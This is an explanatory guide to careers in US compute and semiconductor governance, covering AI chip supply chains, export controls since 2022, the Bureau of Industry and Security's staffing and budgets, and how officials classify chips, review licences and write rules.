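# Careers in compute and semiconductor governance

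## What compute and semiconductor governance is

Compute governance means using control over AI chips and data centres, or information about them, to shape how AI develops. "Compute" is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Semiconductor governance is broader and also covers the factories, machines and materials used to make chips of every sort. Much of compute governance is still only proposed. The part with real legal force is export control, which forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. These rules have created jobs in government agencies, think tanks and nonprofits for people who know chips, supply chains or export law. The United States sets the main chip controls and publishes the most about its staff, so most of the evidence about these jobs is American.

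### AI chips and why frontier models need so many

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the calculations used to train and run AI. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, a type of chip first made for video games), and Google designs its own AI chips. Training a model consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, and an AI chip can do far more of these multiplications at once than an ordinary processor. Saif Khan estimated in 2020 that AI chips were tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient at this work than ordinary processors. 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware* uses this estimate to explain why nobody trains a leading model on general-purpose chips.

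Training a frontier model takes far more than one AI chip. Models improve predictably as developers add compute and data, so the leading companies keep adding both. In 2023, 80,000 Hours estimated that a frontier training run took thousands of chips working for months, with each chip costing up to tens of thousands of dollars. Those numbers are now a minimum, and analysts now measure fleets of AI chips in gigawatts of electricity. The chips also have to be close together, because they constantly pass results to one another and sit idle when the links are slow. For regulators, this means that a chip's usefulness depends on its memory speed and its links to other chips as well as its arithmetic speed.

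### The supply chain

A chip starts as a design file. Engineers lay out its billions of transistors with electronic design automation software, which comes mainly from two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys. Nvidia and AMD, which design the AI chips at the centre of US policy, are also American, and neither owns a chip factory. China's leading AI chips are Huawei's Ascend series.

Making the chip requires some of the most complicated machines in existence. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), names the main suppliers: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Each machine is the size of a living room and costs about $150 million,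 according to a 2023 figure from 80,000 Hours.

The machines go into fabrication plants, or "fabs", which cost billions of dollars and take several years to build. This is the most concentrated stage of the supply chain. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had over 60 percent of the world's contract chipmaking in 2024 and 90 percent of advanced chipmaking, according to the engineer Mark Horowitz in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review.

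A finished AI processor still needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, are the biggest makers. Packaging joins the processor and memory on a shared base. Manufacturers, many of them in Taiwan, then build the packaged chips into servers for sellers such as Dell and Supermicro. Most of the servers end up in large data centres. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service, lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta as the top operators. Some of these companies rent computing over the internet, so a customer can use a chip on another continent without owning it.

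The United States is strong at both ends of this chain and in much of the equipment. The middle of the chain is in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so the US government cannot control chips alone. It has negotiated with the Japanese and Dutch governments to align their equipment controls with its own, and it has written rules that apply to foreign factories.

### Why chips attract regulators, and the doubts

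AI also depends on data and algorithms, but anyone with access to those can copy them. An advanced chip is a physical object that two people cannot both fully use at once, and it comes from very few sources. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, drew this contrast in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. He guessed that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for months at a time, which is few enough for a regulator to track. He wanted a registry of everyone holding more than 5,000 chips, and hoped that companies training the most capable models might one day need a licence to get the computing power.

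The US government has said it aims to slow China's military and technological progress and keep an American lead, which is closer to ordinary national security. The chips in question are the ones in data centres, not the ones inside tanks and rockets, which Heim compared to the chip in a washing machine.

Being able to count chips helps only if someone tracks them, and Heim conceded that AI chips went untracked after sale. The result is diversion, the movement of exported goods to a buyer or country for which they had no licence. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about a kilowatt per chip, plus cooling and other equipment, that would be around a million chips. Part of the evidence is public. China reports importing 75 times as much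 server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. The mismatch alone proves little, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that need no licence. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. The case for large-scale diversion looks strong, but the estimate of its exact size rests on SemiAnalysis's private data.

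A slower-moving worry is that better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a model of a given capability. Wiblin feared that within a decade or two, a home computer might be enough to train a model that once needed a supercomputer. Heim replied that controls gain time. Whoever has the most chips can still train a better model, and the compute used to train the largest models was then doubling every six months. Chip controls can plausibly hold a rival back at the frontier, as Heim argued, but they cannot keep any given level of capability scarce forever.

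Horowitz expects the restrictions to hurt China in the short term but also to push it to develop substitutes, making its chip industry less dependent on the West and less open to Western pressure later. According to the Congressional Research Service, China adopted its national policy of chip self-sufficiency in 2014, eight years before the big US controls, so the controls can't have started that drive, though they may well have sped it up. The substitution is also incomplete, since Huawei used other design firms as fronts to have Ascend chips made at TSMC.

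American companies also lose sales. Direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2024. Supporters of looser rules add that selling American chips to Chinese buyers keeps them dependent on American technology, while opponents think the sales fill gaps in China's own production. US policy has gone back and forth on this, sometimes within a year. 80,000 Hours, which recommends careers in the field, also warns that compute controls could raise international tension, concentrate power or intrude on privacy.

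### How an export control works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Exporters have to work through a series of questions in BIS's regulations.

- What is the item? Controlled goods have a number on the Commerce Control List, which depends on their technical properties.
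- Where is it going? A country chart shows which numbers need a licence for which destinations.
- Who will receive it? The Entity List names foreign organisations to which controlled goods may not go without a licence.
- What will the recipient do with it? Some uses, such as certain military ones, call for a licence whatever the item.

Any one of the answers can be enough to require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells newcomers that even a simple consumer product may need one if the buyer or the purpose is a problem. The buyer was the problem when Cadence sold design software to China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015 for its work on supercomputers. In July 2025 the company pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million in penalties.

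If the exporter needs a licence, it applies to BIS, which consults other agencies and approves or refuses. The rules set a review policy for each type of case. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, though officials can still approve. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh the application on its facts. Changing the review policy can open or close a market even if the list of controlled goods stays the same.

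Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law can also cover a chip made abroad if its maker used American technology, software or equipment, as nearly every maker of advanced chips does. Since October 2022, US rules have also restricted "U.S. persons" from helping certain Chinese fabs (Caixin, *Export Restriction Timeline*, 2025).

### The controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales of top AI chips to China without a licence and restricted the equipment for making them. It closed gaps in October 2023 and added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration dropped in May before anyone had enforced it. That August, BIS approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fit the earlier limits, in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. In January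 2026 it moved the stronger H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A House committee later counted approvals for nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts remote access through foreign data centres and adds licence requirements for five countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. (Its text speaks of "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules had "AI", following an executive order.)

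### Three kinds of expertise

Work on these rules draws on three bodies of knowledge that people usually acquire in different careers.

Hardware expertise is knowing how chips are made and how they perform. Nvidia's response to the 2022 controls shows why this knowledge is useful. Nvidia cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. An official would have had to know how much a slower link hinders a developer, and how easily a designer can change it, to predict this.

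Trade expertise covers who buys from whom, through which distributors and ports, at what price and with what paperwork. The argument about Taiwanese servers draws on this expertise because it depends on customs categories and countries of origin, which a chip designer may never have had to think about.

Legal and regulatory expertise means knowing how officials write and enforce rules, including what a definition covers, what an exporter must have known to be liable, and what evidence will support a penalty.

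The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now has to decide, for example, whether Nvidia may sell H200 chips to a Chinese cloud company. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for a case-by-case review. The chips must stay under limits on speed and memory bandwidth and pass tests at an independent American laboratory. The sales must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. Shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of the shipments to US customers for use in the United States.

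That last condition requires a separate calculation for each product, so an engineer has to judge whether a chip with altered specifications is still the same product. Someone else has to find out whether the chips counted in the American total stayed in the United States. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest single source of diverted chips. If they are right, chips smuggled to China could be inflating the quota for legal sales to China. A lawyer then has to work out whether the exporter's certificate was false and whether BIS could prove it.

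## Who employs people in this field, and how many

Most of the officials who handle such questions work at BIS, a small agency for its job. The fullest published count of its staff comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that Congress funded 403 positions at BIS in fiscal year 2013 and 585 in fiscal year 2024. (A US fiscal year starts in October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends.) Those 585 positions cover everything BIS regulates, from chips and radars to certain firearms, so only some of them involve chips.

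### Licensing and enforcement at BIS

Two units at BIS handle export controls. Export Administration writes the rules and decides licence applications, and Export Enforcement investigates violations and checks where goods ended up. A third office, created in fiscal 2022, deals with foreign technology inside the United States, currently mainly Chinese and Russian components in cars. That office accounts for 104 of the 182 positions BIS gained between 2013 and 2024, so more than half of the agency's growth had little to do with exports.

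Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247. The licensing unit had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the number of applications it processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023. That works out at 114 applications per position at the start and 174 at the end, an increase of about half. (The last staff count is a year later than the last application count, but with one position's difference over eleven years this hardly matters.)

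The ratio is crude and probably understates a licensing officer's workload, because many of the 218 don't process applications. The unit also writes regulations, reviews foreign investment in American companies, handles inspections under arms treaties, and runs "Section 232" investigations into whether imports of a product such as steel threaten national security. These investigations can lead to tariffs, and the Trump administration has started more than a dozen since 2025. If half the unit works on applications, each of those people has about 350 a year.

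The ratio also doesn't reflect how hard an application is to review. BIS took over the licensing of some firearms, ammunition and gun sights from the State Department in 2020, so part of the increase has nothing to do with technology policy, and an application to export ammunition presumably takes less thought than one for a cluster of H200s. Exporters' requests for the unit to classify a product fell by a third, from 5,577 to 3,700. Additions to the Entity List rose from 185 in 2013 to 465 in 2023, and each one needs a case that other agencies will accept. GAO complains that none of these figures comes with the hours the work takes.

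Enforcement staffing roughly kept pace with end-use checks, which rose from 1,033 in 2013 to 1,509 in 2023, or about six per position in both years. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* reports an average of 23 cases per field agent, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations.

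At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the 585 funded positions at BIS were vacant, spread evenly across the licensing unit, enforcement and the newer technology office. BIS had already filled older vacancies, 30 in licensing and 26 in enforcement, by converting temporary staff hired with emergency money after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Applicants may therefore find openings even in a unit whose headcount is flat.

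Nobody knows how many people BIS needs, including BIS. It last planned its whole workforce in 2016, and officials could not tell GAO what had become of that plan because the people who had worked on it had left. BIS later described a staffing model it used for a 2024 assessment but did not give it to GAO. Its budget requests are therefore better evidence of what the administration wants than of how much work there is.

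### The 2027 request

The administration wants much more enforcement. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to support expanding the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and its budget from $122 million to $301 million. The number of enforcement officials posted overseas would rise from 25 to 65. The request for all of BIS is $450 million and 1,077 positions.

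| Funded positions | Fiscal 2013 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 171 | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Rest of BIS | 232 | 338 | about 330 | 408 |
| Total | 403 | 585 | about 630 | 1,077 |

The two approximate figures for 2026 come from subtracting the new posts in the request from its total. Outside enforcement, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) lists 38 specialised engineers and 40 people for Section 232 work. For enforcement, the firm lists 290 agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 40 officers abroad, and Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* adds 23 support specialists. Without the officers abroad, these posts total 370, the difference between 299 and 669, so the 40 officers seem to be already counted among the 290 agents.

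The 38 engineering posts are the ones most obviously meant for people who know hardware. In its 2026 request, BIS asked for 19 engineers, chemists and biologists and 193 more agents. At that time it had 33 technical staff supporting about 150 criminal investigators. The additions would have brought the ratio to about one to seven (52 technical staff for some 343 investigators), although BIS said it would stay similar, at around one to five. The 2027 request has one new engineer for about every eight new agents, compared with one for every ten in the 2026 request.

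It looks as if the 19 positions were never added. They should have brought the part of BIS outside enforcement from 338 positions to 357, but the arithmetic above puts it at about 330. This is an inference, because other positions could have disappeared in the meantime. The budget supports it, since about $36 million of the $44 million that Congress added for 2026 seems to have gone to enforcement.

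Most of the engineers' work would also be for enforcement, rather than deciding which chips China may buy. They would make licence determinations, which are rulings on whether a particular shipment needed a licence, and testify as technical witnesses at trials. *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), a client note from the law firm Sheppard Mullin, points out that the request does nothing about the backlog of licence applications. Enforcement is politically attractive because BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves.

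### What Congress has enacted

As of early December 2026, none of the 2027 increase is law. The last full-year figure is $235 million for fiscal 2026, in a bill President Trump signed on 23 January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026) and a Senate Appropriations Committee bill summary.

The way Congress arrived at that figure is a reason for caution about planning a career move around a proposed budget. BIS had asked for $303 million. The House committee agreed to the full amount, as Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reported, while the Senate committee offered $211 million. The final bill gave BIS 39 percent of the increase it wanted.

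The two chambers are much closer this time. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* again provides the full $450 million requested, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* provides $414.2 million. The Senate committee is now offering more than four-fifths of the requested increase, up from less than a fifth for 2026. A large expansion is more likely than it was a year ago.

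New hiring at BIS probably won't start this winter. The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that senators expect another stopgap lasting until February or March. A stopgap keeps agencies at their existing funding, which for BIS means $235 million a year unless Congress writes in an exception. BIS also can't always spend the money Congress has enacted. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million, about a tenth of BIS's budget, over the objections of senators from both parties, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. BIS has also lost experienced staff since 2025, so some of its hiring will be to replace them.

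### The other federal employers

BIS mainly consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State on licences. Each reviews applications and separately recommends approving, denying or returning them. If they disagree, the case moves up through a series of interagency committees. Reviewers also write conditions into licences, for instance on what a buyer may pass on to China. The work requires much the same knowledge as a licensing post at BIS but gives reviewers less control over the result. Officials at all three departments told GAO that BIS had removed their recommended conditions without consulting them. Some also said they had occasionally recommended denial simply to start a dispute and so get information that BIS had not shared.

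GAO names these departments but doesn't say how many of their staff review applications. The departments can choose not to review whole types of application, so their teams can be smaller than BIS's.

The intelligence agencies want hardware people for a different reason. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates them, has advertised for a Director of the Advanced Compute Campaign. A "campaign" here is an 18-to-36-month project meant to give several agencies a shared capability. This one is meant to connect secure chip manufacturing, the building of computing infrastructure and long-term investment planning.

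The director would build a team covering chip strategy, infrastructure, AI and supercomputing systems, investment analysis and security policy. The team would produce, among other things, a model of how much compute the national security agencies will need, detailed enough to guide budgets and purchasing. The director would also deal with chip manufacturers and the large cloud companies, set standards so that software can move between agencies' systems, and help represent ODNI before Congress and the White House.

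This post is part of the government's effort to get chips for itself. Export controls appear only once in the advertisement, as something the ideal candidate should be familiar with. The post is for a senior executive who has already led large infrastructure projects, so very few readers could apply. A job on the team below is more realistic, though the advertisement does not give the team's size.

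Congress also employs people on chip policy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee questions BIS's leaders and approved a group of export-control bills in April 2026, and the appropriations committees set BIS's budget. The responsible Senate committee is Banking, and two of its members, Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim, introduced a bill in June to reform BIS. The bill would create technical advisory committees on chips, AI and other technologies, with members replaced every three years (Bennet 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). If the bill passes, engineers could advise on the rules through these advisory committees without joining the civil service. Two research bodies, GAO and the Congressional Research Service, support the congressional committees. Their work is much slower than a committee aide's. GAO's study of BIS, for example, took sixteen months.

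None of these offices works on chips full time. A Senate Banking Committee staff member may also cover banking, and the number of people in Congress who spend most of their week on export controls is probably in the tens at most.

### Think tanks and nonprofits

Several research organisations in and around Washington have people working on chips and compute. The best known are CSIS, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the RAND Corporation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). CSIS and CNAS are general foreign-policy and security institutes that cover chips among many other subjects. RAND is much larger and has long done government work. CSET concentrates on technology and security, and IAPS on AI policy.

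Other nonprofits mainly try to influence votes. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) protested when the White House withheld BIS's $20 million in 2025. ARI (2026) then published a letter urging the leaders of both appropriations committees to fund the $215 million increase for 2027. These jobs depend more on being able to track a budget item through Congress than on knowing how chips are made.

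The people working on compute are hard to count, even from a staff list, because an analyst who writes about memory chips in the spring may be writing about Taiwan's defences by the autumn. Fellows and outside contributors make counting harder still. A plausible guess is that three to eight people per organisation spend most of their time on compute.

### Companies, law firms and market analysts

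Every company that sells controlled chips or equipment needs people to classify products, screen customers and apply for licences. Demand for them should be growing. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that government training and outreach have slowed while fines have risen, which leaves companies to work out more of the rules for themselves. Penalties can also be large compared with the cost of compliance staff. Applied Materials, for example, settled a case over chipmaking equipment for $252 million.

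Law firms advise the same companies. Sheppard Mullin has more than 1,200 lawyers, but export control is one practice among many, so firm size is a poor measure of the number of jobs in this field. There are fewer market analysts. SemiAnalysis's work on diversion now overlaps with that of government analysts.

These employers are mostly useful to a career in compute governance as places to learn. Compliance officers are under pressure to get lawful shipments out and keep the company from being fined. That can be socially useful, but it is different from asking whether the rules are any good.

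### Outside the United States

The Japanese and Dutch governments have their own controls on chipmaking equipment, so they need export-control officials too, as do other American partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has enforcement partnerships with Japan and South Korea in one group and with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in another. It also works with countries that goods pass through on their way elsewhere, including Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS names these partners but does not say how many engineers or investigators they have.

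These governments may be more practical employers for people without US citizenship, which the ODNI post requires. The subject matter will depend on the country's place in the supply chain. A Dutch or Japanese official has more reason to know about lithography and etching machines than data-centre processors, while an official in Malaysia or Singapore most needs to know who is buying servers and where the servers go next. The estimate below excludes all of these posts and covers only the United States.

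### How many posts there are

Nobody publishes a total, but the BIS figures allow a rough estimate. It should include only government and nonprofit jobs in which someone spends most of the working week on chips or compute.

BIS has about 630 positions. About 120 are in management and the technology office that deals with cars, which leaves some 510 in licensing and enforcement. The share working mainly on chips is the largest uncertainty. Three of the four big cases that Kessler described to Congress involved chips, chip software or chipmaking equipment, and the fourth involved microelectronics, so the share can't be tiny. But much of the growth since 2022 was for enforcing controls on Russia, and the licensing unit also handles firearms, tariffs and treaties. A fifth to two-fifths seems reasonable, which gives 100 to 200 posts.

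If the same shares apply, BIS's licensing unit would have about 40 to 80 chip posts. Reviewers at Defense, Energy and State see many of the same applications. If they have between half as many chip posts as the licensing unit and the same number, they would add 20 to 80. The intelligence agencies and Congress together might add 10 to 50, but that range is little better than a guess. Ten to twenty think tanks and nonprofits with three to eight people each would add 30 to 160.

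| Employer | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| BIS licensing and enforcement | 100 | 200 |
| Defense, Energy and State reviewers | 20 | 80 |
| Intelligence agencies and Congress | 10 | 50 |
| Think tanks and nonprofits | 30 | 160 |
| Total | 160 | 490 |

The American field probably has between 160 and 490 posts, including vacancies. If chips took up three-fifths of BIS's work, the top of the range would be closer to 640. Including company compliance teams and law firms would raise the total further, quite possibly by more than the table's total.

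Few of these posts will be open in any given month, and the 2027 budget could change the number more than anything else now expected. The full request would add 408 positions in enforcement and engineering. If the same shares of these worked on chips, that would be 80 to 160 positions. Most of the new positions would go to criminal investigators.

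## Working inside an export-control agency

A criminal investigation into a smuggled chip depends on earlier work by other officials. They wrote a rule that covers the chip, determined that the particular model falls under it and, if the exporter applied for a licence, decided whether to grant one. Classification is the place to start, because all the other work uses classification numbers.

### Classifying a chip

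Classifying a chip means working out whether it fits 3A090, the Commerce Control List's entry for AI chips. Exporters normally do this themselves. BIS staff do it when an exporter asks for a ruling, when they check a licence application, and when they have to determine whether a particular transaction required a licence. GAO counted 3,411 such determinations in 2023, up from 2,222 in 2013.

The main measure in the entry is total processing performance (TPP). AI chips can calculate with long numbers for accuracy or short ones for speed, and halving the length roughly doubles the rate. TPP multiplies the rate by the length, so a chip scores about the same whichever length its maker advertises.

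TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Manufacturers count that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An official who starts from the operations per second on a data sheet should therefore not double that figure again.

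The other measure is performance density, which is the TPP for each square millimetre of silicon.

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

The "applicable" area includes only logic dies with the three-dimensional transistors that leading factories have used for about a decade, so it excludes the memory stacks beside the processor.

Nvidia's A100, its leading data-centre chip in 2020, has a published speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 4,992, and dividing that by a die area of 826 mm² gives a density of 6.04. Multiplying the 8-bit speed of 624 trillion by 8 also gives 4,992. The same calculation works for the H100, which followed the A100, and for the H20, if the H20's die is the same size as the H100's.

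| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 |
| H100 (SXM version) | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 |

Entry 3A090 has had two paragraphs for processors since late 2023.

- Paragraph a covers a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more if its density is at least 5.92.
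- Paragraph b covers a weaker band. A chip falls into it with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The A100 and H100 both fall under paragraph a. The H20 falls under neither paragraph. Its TPP is 32 points short of 2,400 and its density is 9 percent short of 3.2, so Nvidia evidently designed it to stay below both thresholds.

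These thresholds appear to remain in force. Neither the summary of changes that opens BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), nor Morrison Foerster's list of them includes new performance limits for the entry. An official would still check the current text before signing anything.

The arithmetic is easy, so mistakes mostly come from using the wrong inputs. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists its 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, but notes that this is "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The regulation uses the speed without the shortcut, which is half as high. An official who misses the note gets a TPP of 31,664. The error doesn't matter for the H100, which is far above 4,800 either way.

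The error would matter for the H200, which has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same calculating speed. The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China only if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies with its correct TPP of 15,824, but with the wrong figure the exporter would face a presumption of denial. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900, so an overestimate of half a percent would put it over the limit.

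Some of the tests concern what a chip was designed and marketed for. A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres, so an official may have to read sales brochures as well as data sheets. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, had a TPP of about 5,300, and Nvidia brought out a slower version for China.

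A factory that makes chips for other companies has a harder problem because it may not know what a customer's design is for. US rules now presume that certain advanced logic chips are data-centre chips under paragraph a. The presumption doesn't hold if the designer is on an approved or authorised list or the factory can rebut it in another permitted way. This makes it harder to use front companies as Huawei did at TSMC. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule removes some of the ways to rebut the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Officials who handle these cases need to be equally skilled at investigating company records and understanding circuits.

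Classifying chipmaking equipment takes another kind of knowledge. Under a January 2025 rule (Federal Register, 2025), a lithography machine that uses light of 193 nanometres or longer falls under the stricter of two entries if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less, by a set formula, and can align one layer with the next to within 1.5 nanometres. The formula multiplies the wavelength by 0.25 and divides by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. A modern immersion machine, which has water between the lens and the wafer, has an aperture of 1.35, and 193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 is about 36 nanometres. A dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 comes out at about 52 nanometres, which is above the 45-nanometre limit.

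All modern immersion machines pass the resolution test, so their classification depends on alignment. A machine whose alignment figure is between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres falls under a separate entry with its own licence requirements. A lithography engineer would already know what affects that figure, while a processor designer would probably need time to learn it.

### Deciding a licence

An American company that wants to sell 2,000 H200s to a cloud company in China has to give BIS the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, and explain any change in these since the chip's launch. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens customers, and list the expected remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. BIS estimated that the application takes 29.7 minutes to fill in, which almost certainly doesn't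 include the time needed to gather the evidence.

The case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States. H200s made in Taiwan therefore have to go to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests a sample it chooses, before they can go to China. Direct shipments from Taiwan would still face a presumption of denial.

BIS's regulations, which follow a 1995 executive order, set a deadline for each step of the review.

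| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to the other departments | 9 | 9 |
| Defense, Energy and State recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department appeals, and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 5 + 11 | 69 |
| A department appeals again, and the Export Administration Review Board votes | 5 + 11 | 85 |
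| A department appeals to the President | 5 | 90 |

Most of the work for a hardware specialist comes in the first 39 days. The licensing officer at BIS checks the classification and considers whether the order makes sense. For example, a company doesn't need 2,000 H200s to run a customer-service chatbot for a small retailer. Reviewers at Defense look for possible military uses, Energy has experts on nuclear weapons and supercomputers, and State considers relations with the country concerned. A department that doesn't answer within its 30 days is treated as having no objection, so an overworked reviewer can lose the chance to object by missing the deadline.

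According to GAO, an appointee of the Commerce Secretary chairs the Operating Committee, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA send nonvoting representatives. The chair decides after hearing from the others. The Commerce Secretary also chairs the Export Administration Review Board, whose other voting members are the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. Commerce therefore has the strongest position in the Operating Committee, the lowest level, but the other departments can appeal to their own political leaders.

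The 90-day clock on an application stops while BIS waits for information from the applicant, a check on the buyer abroad or an assurance from a foreign government, so the application can stay open much longer than 90 days without anyone missing a deadline.

Reviewers may also lack information that another part of the government already has. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system and passes them to the other departments through a classified Defense system. It posts its reports on whether foreign buyers are genuine to a third site, also classified, that few people at Defense and Energy can open. Energy officials told GAO that they don't always know when such a report exists. A reviewer without the clearance or login for that site could therefore recommend approving a chip sale without seeing a report that casts doubt on the buyer.

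Many licences come with conditions, and writing a good one takes technical knowledge. A ban on military use is almost impossible to check, so it is better to set terms that an investigator can check later, such as requiring the buyer to keep the chips at a named address, record who rents them, and allow visits by US officials.

Even a good condition may be left out of the final licence. Defense officials gave GAO seven examples of licences from which BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had already agreed to. The officials discovered this only when they looked through old licences for precedents. BIS replied that it had eventually imposed conditions on two of the seven. It said the conditions deleted from three others only repeated promises the exporter had already made, and those deleted from the last two concerned goods or uses that weren't part of the application. BIS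 relied on a memorandum it had sent to the departments in 2014. Defense officials called the memorandum outdated and confusing, and said it had never allowed BIS to act alone.

GAO did not decide whether any of the deleted conditions mattered, and BIS may well have been right about some of them. Seven licences are also very few compared with the tens of thousands of applications BIS processes each year. The deletions probably did more harm to the other departments' trust in BIS. A department that expects its conditions to be deleted has a reason to recommend denial instead, which sends more cases into dispute. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult the departments before making such changes.

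### Writing a rule

BIS's October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, shows how one badly chosen threshold can weaken a control. Its version of entry 3A090 covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

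The A800 did not meet the second condition because its interconnect was slower, so it needed no licence under the entry. Nvidia didn't have to design a new processor, because the A100 has twelve links of 50 gigabytes per second each and the A800 has eight.

BIS had a sensible reason to include link speed, since a fast chip with slow links is much less useful for training. But it set the limit at exactly the A100's speed, so Nvidia could free the chip from control by slowing its links even slightly. A limit of 200 GB/s would have forced Nvidia to degrade the chip far more.

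The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule, replacing the old paragraph with the present paragraphs a and b. It dropped the link-speed test, so the A800 and H800 came under control along with the chips they were based on. It also introduced performance density.

The density threshold is meant to stop a company from selling the same performance in smaller pieces. If an A100 were cut in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well under 4,800, and a customer could buy two and connect them. But each half would still have a density of 6.04, above the 5.92 threshold, so paragraph a would cover it. Thirds, with a TPP of 1,664, would also be covered. Quarters, at 1,248, would not be, but a customer would have to link four times as many chips.

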